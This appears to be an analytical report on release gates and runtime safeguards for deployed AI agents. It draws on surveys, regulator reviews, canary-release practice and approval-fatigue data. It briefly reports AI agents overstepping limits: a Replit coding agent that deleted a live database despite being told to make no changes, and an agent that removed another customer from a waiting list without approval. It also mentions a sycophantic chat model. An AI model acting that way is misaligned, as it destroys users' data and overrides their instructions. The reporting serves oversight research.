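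According to the substitution explanation, many companies have chosen to rely on other safeguards instead of a formal release gate. If this is right, outsiders who could see inside these companies would find no gate, and the people responsible would defend its absence. If the hidden-controls explanation were right, outsiders would find a gate.

Their best argument is that a limit works even if nobody knows how the agent will behave. The retailer's tests couldn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%, and they covered only one version. The £2,000 cap holds at any failure rate, even after the provider updates the model. A team that can't measure an agent well may do better to limit the damage than to spend a month estimating how likely it is.

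### How production teams limit their agents

The teams that Pan and colleagues studied named reliability as their biggest challenge, yet their agents had reached users. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits the teams placed on the agents. Of the 60 survey respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five.

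Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but not which task comes next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox and with rigorous automated checks.

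Other teams restricted what their agents could do. An agent that investigates outages can read the company's systems and write a bug report, but an engineer has to make the repair. Another agent has only the permissions of the employee using it. Three teams whose agents could make changes ran them in sandboxes and applied rule-based checks before anything went live. Some open-source projects test whether limits like these work. Teams also often released their agents to their own employees first.

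These limits don't cover every kind of harm. A refund takes a single step, so a cap of 10 steps would not stop a wrong one. The intervention may not amount to approval, since a chart in the paper calls it "user intervention", which could include a user typing the next request. Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting records but not from showing them to the wrong person, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. The interviewed teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality ahead of security, and that their security came implicitly from designs such as read-only access.

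The interviews show that teams deliberately restrict agents for reliability, but not that the restrictions replaced a gate. A team with a fixed workflow and a sandbox may also have someone who can refuse a release. The limits may also have loosened since 2025. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of research Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

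### What research on software approvals found

Software engineers argued about release approvals long before they began releasing AI agents. The best-known evidence against requiring such approvals comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that now belongs to Google. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 professionals about how their teams release software and sorted the teams into four groups using four measures. The table gives the typical results for the best and worst groups.

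| Measure | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from committing code to running it live | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that cause a failure needing repair | 0–15% | 46–60% |

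Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required an outside body to approve significant changes. This body might be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that authorises changes.

That figure alone is weak evidence about safety. Two of the four measures concern speed, so a process that makes teams wait will push them towards the low group even if it prevents failures. DORA looked at failures separately and found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower failure rate. The data also supported the idea that extra approvals increase failures, because they slow releases down, teams then put more changes into each release, and larger releases fail more often.

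*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The book's evidence was that outside approval slowed teams down and had no correlation with the failure rate. But a failure rate counts a misaligned button and a lost database as one failure each, so an approval process that prevented one disaster every few years would hardly affect it.

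Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a survey. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Teams with many failures would then have more approvals than other teams, even if the approvals helped somewhat.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, had better data because it could ask firms for their own records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million changes that 23 firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the changes that firms classed as major. Change advisory boards were a key control on major changes, but they approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year.

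Firms send the boards their most complex changes, which might have failed even more often without review, so the higher failure rate doesn't show that the boards were useless. A low refusal rate is as hard to interpret here as it would be at Microsoft, but a board that never refuses a change would have trouble showing that it affects releases.

Other results in the same review support both sides. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, as supporters of substitution would expect. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also had fewer failures. Firms that did more of their work using DevOps, which merges the teams that write software with those that run it, had slightly more failures, but the FCA considered the sample too small for a definite conclusion.

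All this evidence concerns ordinary software, and even there DORA recommends checks before release. It recommends that a colleague review each change, that the development platform record the approval, and that automated checks block bad changes even after the colleague has approved them. One such check might block any change that raises computing costs above a threshold. Together, these steps do most of what a release gate does, but faster and closer to the development work.

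DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. It would still let senior boards decide business questions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth the added risk. The retailer's head of payments decides that kind of question. She is outside the team, but she has test results and knowledge of the refund policy that a board reviewing thirty unrelated changes may lack.

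### How a staged rollout takes the place of one approval

The alternative to a single approval is a series of small decisions, most of which software can make. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes this method, known as canarying.

1. Developers make a small, self-contained change, and automated tests check it.
2. Software sends a small share of live traffic, say 5%, to the new version (the canary). The rest stays on the old version.
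3. Monitoring compares the two versions on a few measures that matter to users, such as failed requests and response times.
4. If the canary is clearly worse, the software pauses the release and restores the old version, or calls an engineer. If the results are similar, it gives the new version more traffic and repeats the comparison.

Suppose the new version fails on 20% of requests. Releasing it to every user at once would make 20% of all requests fail, but sending only 5% of traffic to the canary limits that to 1%. That rate is too low to notice in a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot each version separately.

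A release with only one change is easier to withdraw, and if something goes wrong, there are few possible causes to check. It also helps if the team can withdraw a release without having to persuade anyone first. Google Cloud describes a rule that the releasing team rolls back first and investigates afterwards, even when it only has reasonable grounds to suspect an error. Engineers who instead write a fix under pressure often make things worse.

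Companies have a growing reason to work like this because AI now writes much of their code. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen at CloudKitchens, presents canary releases as a lighter safeguard for a time when careful human inspection may not be enough. CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the extra code changes by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back.

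The results depend on how good those safeguards are. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) summarise a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. They argue that more changes cause instability where teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback.

A canary can gate the wider release, but not the release to the first 5% of users. Under Google's guidance, testing before the canary should already have given "reasonable confidence that the release is safe", so Google's practice does not justify skipping that testing.

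### What a rollback cannot undo

Engineers can restore the old version of a web page for the next visitor by rolling it back, but a retailer that rolls back its refund agent does not recover the money the agent has already refunded by mistake.

Actions that are hard to reverse may be rare among agents overall. The Anthropic research that jc-aiwiki summarises classed only 0.8% of tool calls, across many kinds of agent, as irreversible, for example emailing a customer. But the refund agent's purpose is to pay out money, so nearly every successful run ends in an action that is hard to reverse.

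A staged rollout reduces how many people a fault reaches, but not how badly it affects each of them. It is therefore a good safeguard for an agent that issues £40 refunds, but a poor one for an agent that can delete a customer's only copy of a file or a company's database.

A canary can also miss rare failures. Suppose customers make 10,000 forbidden refund requests a year, as in the earlier example, and the retailer runs its canary on 5% of traffic for a week. The canary will receive about ten of those requests. If the agent wrongly pays one in five, the chance of at least one bad payment is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the agent's first version wrongly paid only two in 300. At that rate, the chance of a bad payment during the week is about 6%, and the retailer would almost certainly release the version to everyone.

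The test before release had an 87% chance of exposing the same fault, because the retailer had collected 300 forbidden requests for it. The canary would take about seven months to receive that many. A gate can focus on the most important cases without waiting for customers to produce them during a rollout.

A bad payment may also go unnoticed when it happens. Google describes monitoring for signals such as error codes and slow responses, but a forbidden refund produces neither. One agent in Pan and colleagues' interviews prepares insurance cases, and its builders learn of mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment, after a week-long canary release would have ended.

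Even good monitoring may compare the agent with the wrong thing. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes Google's automated system for judging canaries, which tests whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the old one, not whether either is healthy. If the old agent paid forbidden refunds, a new one that pays them equally often will pass. An agent's first release has no old version to compare it with, although the retailer could compare the agent with its staff.

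A model provider's update can also bypass the deployer's rollout, so all customers get the new behaviour on the same day. The deployer may not know about the update, since most firms in the FCA review did not track their suppliers' changes. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the deployer cannot roll back to it.

### When people approve more than they read

Human approval can stop an irreversible action, such as a payment, only if the person checks the request before approving it. Practitioners at the 12 companies discussed earlier worried that reviewers couldn't keep up with agents, and records from coding agents support this concern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. It adds that the automatic check it offers instead is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

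A high acceptance rate could mean that most requests are harmless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and asked them directly about attention. They recruited through social media and the research platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after strict screening for bots and careless answers. The respondents lived in 25 countries, with 64% in the United States, and half used coding agents daily.

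Survey respondents reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 203 developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for letting it use the internet or outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They checked the agent's code but not always its actions, and a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

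Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness.

Heavy use of agents, at least as the survey measured it, explains little of the difference. People who use agents heavily might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for how each person was recruited. Before the adjustment, the odds of approving without close review (the share who did divided by the share who did not) were about 3.0 times as high in the aware group. Afterward they were 2.8 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 5.8.

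The result may have another explanation, since the researchers did not measure workload or the kind of task, and either could affect both answers. They also can't tell which came first, and some developers may know about an incident because they approved the action that caused it. The result is no reason to think that warnings make people careless, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on them to prevent carelessness.

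The answers are also self-reported, and Wu and colleagues point out that quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar and low-risk. That defence is weaker for the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven types of action.

If developers relaxed one control because they had strengthened another, those who gave their agents more autonomy should have used more safeguards, such as restricted access or logs. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of ten safeguards and found no significant relationship in any of the 110 pairs. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. These results describe individual habits, not company policy, but these developers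 do not appear to have been substituting one safeguard for another.

Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer, and it recommends more monitoring after release, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's data offer some support for this view. As users gain experience, the share of sessions in which they let Claude Code act without asking rises from 20% to over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step.

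Watching an agent requires someone to be there, though, and nobody watches a refund agent overnight. It also requires a record of what the agent did, but only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions.

Better approval requests might help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show each change line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action. A request that read "pay £45 to this customer, whose order is 60 days past the return date" would give a refund clerk something similar to check. The researchers leave it to future experiments to test whether such previews improve decisions.

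### When the other safeguards are enough

Other safeguards can reasonably replace a release gate when a limit outside the model keeps the worst outcome tolerable. The outage agent that can only write bug reports is a good example, provided its reports stay inside the company. An engineer reads each report before changing anything, and a bad one wastes her time. A gate for that agent might take more work than it saved.

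Agents that pay people or write to them need a safeguard that acts before the action is final. The retailer's £2,000 daily cap is one such safeguard, and a delay is another. If the payment system holds each refund for a day, staff can compare the day's refunds with the policy and cancel the wrong ones before the money is sent. The delay helps only if someone checks the refunds, and there must be few enough to check by hand unless software can do it.

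Staged rollout can largely replace a release gate when failures are frequent enough to appear in the first group of users and monitoring can detect them within hours. An agent that recommends songs meets both conditions. For the refund agent, the retailer would need an additional check, such as sending its 300 forbidden requests, with payments switched off, through the canary alongside the real traffic.

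Someone has to test any safeguard before customers depend on it. In Im's experiments, checks on individual actions did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and one check rejected legitimate requests because it received incomplete records. The retailer should attempt a forbidden refund, try to exceed the cap and practise switching the agent off. If it writes down the required result for each test and doesn't launch until it gets those results, it has built a small release gate for the safeguards, which are much easier to test than the agent's judgement.

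Relying on other safeguards becomes an excuse when nobody has checked that they can replace a gate. A team may point to human approval without knowing how often its reviewers refuse anything, or call its release staged although each stage begins on a set date regardless of earlier results. It may have a rollback plan that no one has tried since the provider retired the old model. The problem can also develop over time, as when a team sensibly releases a read-only agent without a gate and somebody later lets it issue refunds without reconsidering that decision.

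## How size, regulation and type of task affect gating

If poor testing methods are the main obstacle, companies should have far more gates for agents that book appointments than for agents that write market reports. If the main obstacle is that companies give gates low priority, they should add them quickly after a large fine or a bad accident. The table gives predictions of this kind for five comparisons. Each cell describes what companies' internal records should show if the given explanation accounted for most of the missing gates.

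| Comparison | Immaturity | Hidden controls | Low priority | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small companies | Slightly more gates in large ones, which can afford more tests | Many more in large ones, though outsiders can't see them | More in large ones, where a fault costs more, unless nobody owns the decision | Fewer in large ones for similar agents, because staged rollouts work better there |
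| Regulated and unregulated companies | Little difference for the same task, but regulated companies hold back more agents | Gates in large companies of both kinds | More in regulated ones, which face penalties and must name someone responsible | More only where a rule demands them |
| Tasks that are easy and hard to check | Far more for easy tasks | No difference | More where failure is expensive, however easy the check | Fewer where other limits contain the damage |
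| After a serious incident | Tighter limits or withdrawal of the agent, but no gate | A new test in an existing gate | A new gate within weeks, using existing tests | A stronger version of the safeguard that failed |
| After a binding rule | Missed deadlines, withdrawn agents or weak tests | More disclosure, with little change inside | New gates shortly before the deadline | Formal approval on top of existing safeguards, with little effect on harm |

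The low-priority explanation predicts that smaller firms skip gates more often, because a gate costs about the same to build however many requests an agent handles, while the damage it can prevent grows with the number of requests. At the first version's error rate, a retailer with 10,000 forbidden refund requests a year would lose about £2,700. A shop with 500 would lose about £130, so it could sensibly skip a test set that costs £800. The substitution explanation predicts that larger firms skip gates more often, because a staged rollout can replace tests only if it gets enough traffic. A canary on 5% of traffic would receive about ten forbidden requests a week at the retailer but only about one every two weeks at the shop, which is hardly enough.

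Regulation can make the consequences of a failure more serious and require a company to name someone responsible. Both should help if companies give gates low priority or have put no one in charge of them. Neither provides a way to test work that experts grade differently, so if the immaturity explanation is right, a regulated company would mostly respond by not deploying agents.

Comparing types of task is the best way to test the immaturity explanation, which predicts large differences in gating between them, while the hidden-controls explanation predicts none. If low priority were the main cause, a company would gate the tasks that could do it the most damage. If substitution were the main cause, it would omit the gate wherever a permission, a spending cap or a way to reverse the action kept losses small.

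After a serious incident, managers care more about the agent, but they have the same testing methods as the week before. A gate that appears within weeks must therefore rely on tests the company could have run earlier, which suggests those tests had been a low priority. If the company tightens the agent's permissions instead, it may think permissions protect customers better, or it may have no test to base a gate on. A binding rule also changes companies' motives, but they know in advance when it takes effect and may produce the required documents without changing what they release.

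### Large and small companies

None of the surveys or interview studies described so far compares release gates in large and small companies. The Harness and Monte Carlo surveys left out organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, the IBM interviews covered one very large company, and the small asset manager was a simulation.

Case studies published by IMDA show what approval can look like at different companies. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency according to what they can do and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Those at the higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects, with testing "where appropriate". MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run. It will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until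 that software is in place, which is close to a release gate for a whole class of agents.

A company doesn't need to be as large as MSD to decide such things in advance. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, replaced its own IT-support system with an agent and saved $121,000 a year in licences, which suggests it is far smaller than MSD. Before launch, it scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA presents both companies as examples of good practice, so neither shows what is usual for a company of its size.

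### Approval before use in banking and medicine

For 15 years, US banks had guidance that came close to describing a release gate. Under SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, people who had not built a model were to validate it, and riskier models were to get more validation before first use. If the validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model until it had resolved them, except under very tight constraints. Staff who controlled model risk were to have authority to restrict a model's use.

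The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the version from the regulator of national banks, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes them from the guidance. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but it covers an agent that assembles the loan file only if the agent relies on such a model for part of the work.

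*OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) describes the guidance as explicitly non-enforceable on its own terms, even for the models it covers. The regulators planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI separately, according to a July note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). US banks must still obey consumer-protection and anti-money-laundering laws when they use agents. But the guidance doesn't ask banks to validate agents, so it can't show whether current methods for testing them would satisfy a bank regulator.

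US law is stricter about medical devices. A manufacturer generally can't sell a moderate- or high-risk device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved it. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. For the highest-risk devices, it has to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

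Whether an agent needs this approval depends on its intended purpose. An agent that diagnoses disease from scans would normally count as a device, but one that books a hospital's appointments would not, because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for administrative support. For devices that change often, section 515C of the Act allows a manufacturer to ask the FDA to approve a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

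The FDA announced in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, so existing tests can satisfy a strict regulator for some kinds of AI. Most of these devices are for radiology and do one narrow job, such as flagging a suspected stroke on a scan. The manufacturer can test such a device by comparing its results with specialists' readings. An agent that chooses its own steps across several hospital systems would be much harder to test, and the authorisations are weak evidence that a manufacturer could do it.

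### What governments ask of deployers

Singapore's framework and the main guidance from Australia and its partners both recommend tests before release, but neither is binding. Companies in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow the framework, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

IMDA's framework recommends that deployers test the whole sequence of an agent's work as well as its final answer, checking whether it completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Deployers should repeat the tests in an environment close to the real one, release the agent gradually, and define in advance which changes require a new review. The framework mentions a "green light" for deployment, but its example of how to divide responsibilities gives nobody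 the job of deciding whether a tested agent may go live. In that example, senior leaders decide the permitted uses and product teams run the tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends sandbox tests and simulated attacks before an agent enters production. The agencies advise deployers to widen the agent's access in stages and use continuing evaluations to decide when to expand or withdraw it. They also recommend recording who owns the risk, but don't say that this person can block a release.

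One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why a single check at launch isn't enough. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

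The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of the security evaluations they recommend, that results vary between scenarios, and that tests only partly reflect real conditions. These weaknesses can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The warnings strongly support the immaturity explanation, at least on security, and they come from organisations that don't sell testing products. The agencies still want companies to test before release. Until methods improve, they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

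### The delayed European rules

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for high-risk systems, but they don't yet apply. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of such a system to test it before sale or first use against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider is the company that puts its name on the system, even if another company trained the model. It must also have the system assessed against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that the system meets them, and keep the documents for ten years. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

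These duties include most parts of a release gate. They require criteria, evidence and a signed record, and a system that fails the requirements can't lawfully go on sale. However, the provider chooses the thresholds and could choose lenient ones. Deployers have lighter duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Public bodies and some companies, including banks that score people's credit, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

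The Act covers an agent if its use is high-risk, which would normally include ranking job applicants but not handling refunds.

These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates. Until December 2027 at the earliest, nobody can compare companies before and after the duties start to apply.

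Lawmakers postponed the deadline because they wanted the necessary standards and support measures in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. This is some evidence for the immaturity explanation, although a company that had simply put off its preparations would also welcome the extra time.

California's 2025 law already applies. Microsoft had an approval procedure for frontier models before the law and revised it partly in response, which fits the hidden-controls explanation. But one company's response doesn't show how others responded, and the procedure doesn't cover customers' agents. There is no good data on whether a binding rule leads deployers to gate their agents.

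### When regulated companies choose easier tasks

Even a careful comparison of how many gates regulated and unregulated companies have could mislead, because the two groups may use different agents. One of IMDA's case studies, for example, covers Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. Its agent drafts memos on where a client's wealth came from, using documents such as tax filings, company reports and dividend statements. The bank allows it only the narrow tasks of extracting figures, drafting and checking. The agent starts work only when a predefined process triggers it, and it can't decide whether to accept a client. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo.

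IMDA's account doesn't make clear whether the bank had a release gate with required test results. If the bank had one, regulation might have given it a stronger motive to build it. But the bank had also chosen a task that is fairly easy to gate, since a reviewer can check each figure in the memo against its source document.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose regulated and unregulated companies both gate 70% of their agents that do easy tasks and 20% of those that do hard ones. If 80% of regulated companies' agents do easy tasks, those companies gate 60% of their agents overall. If only 30% of unregulated companies' agents do easy tasks, those companies gate 35%. The difference of 25 percentage points comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

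Regulation may still have had an effect here, because it could be why the regulated companies chose easier tasks. It would then have changed which agents they built, without making them test those agents more strictly. The security agencies' advice encourages companies to choose easier tasks, and so do rules that demand evidence nobody can produce. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe a safety-regulated company that faced such rules and kept its risk-assessment agents experimental.

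Unregulated companies can also restrict their agents, as Dayos did by forbidding its agent to make security changes. A fair comparison would therefore need regulated and unregulated companies that use agents for similar tasks and are of similar size, because regulated companies such as banks are often large. No study described so far makes that comparison. Even the FCA's review of software changes included no unregulated firms.

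### Easy and hard tasks

Software is among the easiest kinds of agent work to check because, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a program can verify the output and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to judge it, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Most of the uses that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found were close to coding for a similar reason. Both reports are about where agents perform well or where companies adopt them, and neither includes a count of release gates.

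In the AI Agent Index, two of the four agents with their own system card, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents. This is weak evidence that agents are more likely to have a card when their work is easy to test. But large model developers produced all four, so the cards may reflect the developers' size and habits more than the ease of testing code.

Tasks that are easy to check also tend to have low stakes. Dayos lets its agent reset passwords on its own. It is easy to tell whether a reset worked, and Dayos can reverse it if something goes wrong, so this choice is consistent with either immaturity or substitution. Its scoring system covered severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, but not how easily anyone could test the agent beforehand. Stability Solutions, which builds tools for verifying data, gave its 26 internal agents wide access to company information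 but had staff vet incoming messages to its first public-facing agent because of the greater risk of attack by strangers.

Even a task that is hard to check usually has parts that are easy to check. City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an agent that answers questions about the business. Judging whether its summary of a sector's performance is good takes expertise, but a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, could test whether the agent kept confidential data from the wrong employees. The test used seven user accounts and covered four areas of the business. Knovel asked indirect questions about information each account wasn't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

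Google and several Singapore agencies ran a similar test on an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. They checked whether it left out personal details that an application didn't need, and in many cases it included them. A deployer could make either test part of a release gate without agreeing on what a perfect answer looks like. Whether companies gate easy tasks more often is still unknown.

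### After something goes wrong

The clearest documented change to a release process followed a fairly mild harm caused by a Claude Code prompt instruction, which Anthropic withdrew in April 2026. The company promised to run broad evaluations for every change to that prompt. It could have run a suitable test before release but had not required one, which suggests that the missing gate reflected low priority more than immature testing methods. Still, its earlier testing had given it no obvious reason to expect the fault. OpenAI made a comparable promise after the sycophancy episode, but that concerned a chat model, not an agent.

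Replit responded differently to a more serious failure. In July 2025 its coding agent, which builds software from written instructions, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the company had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not act.

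Both of Replit's changes are runtime controls, as the substitution explanation predicts. They protect customers even if nobody can predict when the agent will ignore an instruction, so they would also be a sensible response to immature tests. Separating the databases also gives Replit's customers a point between development and live use where they could place their own gate.

Official advice after incidents can also lead people to use agents for a narrower range of tasks. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The Directorate advised individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

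These cases are too few to show how companies usually respond. All of them also became public, so the companies had to answer to customers and reporters. If an agent made the same kind of mistake in a company's internal accounts, the company might add a strict new gate or change nothing, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

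## A study that could separate the explanations

The predictions in the previous section's table concern companies' internal records of their agent releases. A study of these records across companies could have two stages. First, reviewers would read the records to find out which companies have gates and whether those gates ever stop a release. Then researchers would give companies without gates what they may be missing, such as a way to test their agents or a person in charge, and see which of them start using a gate.

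### Choosing companies and releases

The first stage needs companies that differ in size and regulation. Researchers could recruit 60, with 15 in each of four groups: large regulated, large unregulated, small regulated and small unregulated. Where possible, they would study two agents from each company, one whose work is easy to check, such as booking appointments, and one whose work is hard to check, such as drafting market reports. A difference between two agents in the same company can't come from the company's size, regulator or general attitude to testing. The two agents should also be able to do similar amounts of damage, because the low-priority explanation predicts more gates where agents can do more damage.

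The unit of study should be the agent release, since a company may gate some releases of an agent and not others. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to rating how well developers have engineered an agent. Each rating applies to one released version and lapses when the next version comes out. For each agent, reviewers could examine the first launch and two later changes drawn at random from the log of what went live, for a total of 360 releases. Releases from one company will resemble each other, so any calculation has to treat the company, not the release, as the independent observation.

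Reviewers should also ask for agents that the company cancelled or is still holding back, because a list of agents in use would leave them out.

### The records to collect

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) comes closest to this design. The British regulator chose ten firms of different sizes that use algorithms to trade. It read each firm's self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

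This method revealed differences that an outsider could not have seen. Most firms had documented procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm. Some tested their algorithms but had no formal written policy for doing so. Others had no formal deployment procedure, and often nobody was clearly responsible for important steps. All ten had adequate controls on individual trades, but the FCA still told firms to test algorithms properly before deployment, so it did not accept those controls as a full substitute for testing. The published review uses "most" and "some" instead of giving numbers of firms, and it does not report how often anyone stopped a deployment. A study of agents would need both figures. Researchers could start from the FCA's data request, which it released in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a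 freedom-of-information request.

For each agent release, the reviewers would collect five kinds of evidence covering the four parts of a gate and any times someone bypassed it.

| Evidence | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|
| Written criteria | The file's history shows that they existed before the tests |
| Test results | They concern the exact version released and predate the release |
| Decision-maker | The record names a person, and a refusal by that person would stop the release |
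| Releases held or reversed | The record gives the reason, the length of the delay and what changed |
| Exceptions | The record shows who allowed a release that missed a criterion, and why |

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a standard for weighing such evidence. *AS 2201* ranks four ways of checking that a control works, from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching them use it, reading the documents it produces, and carrying it out again. Asking alone is never enough. Auditors must also check separately whether the control would work if people followed it and whether people with the necessary authority do follow it. A release policy is useful only for the first check. The second requires evidence that people followed the policy, such as a dated refusal.

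Interviews alone therefore can't separate hidden controls from low priority. Suppose an engineer says that launch dates matter more than testing and that she has never seen anyone stop a release. Her company may have no gate, or it may have a launch committee that she never meets. If that committee rejected her agent last spring and her manager told her only that the date had moved, she would give the same answer. Her manager could make the opposite mistake and describe a policy that he wrongly believes people follow. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers, and six described priorities that differed between teams. In such a company, no single employee can describe the whole release process. Reviewers still need interviews to understand the records, for example to learn why a launch moved by three weeks.

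Companies would show these records only in confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors of leading AI companies see incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, in secure environments where necessary. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers a confidentiality agreement and careful handling enough for documents about procedures, but recommends an isolated "clean room" and time limits for more sensitive technical material. Most of the evidence in the table is about procedures, so reviewers could avoid the strictest arrangements.

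Some companies have already agreed to more intrusive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. A retailer's release records are less sensitive, but a retailer also has less to gain from an outside assessment.

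### Whether two reviewers would agree

Two people can read the same file and disagree about whether a release passed through a gate. Naik and colleagues measured the extent of this problem for a related judgement. AgentStripes assigns an agent one of eight levels (0 to 7 stripes) based on 40 capabilities, such as whether its runs have a limit. Three LLM judges rate each capability from 0 to 3, software checks that their quotations appear in the agent's files, and fixed rules convert the ratings into a level.

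The researchers applied the method to 30 public projects. When a second panel of judges assessed the same files, 27 of the 30 levels were the same. Some of these would have matched by luck, because nearly all the projects were at the lowest two levels. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

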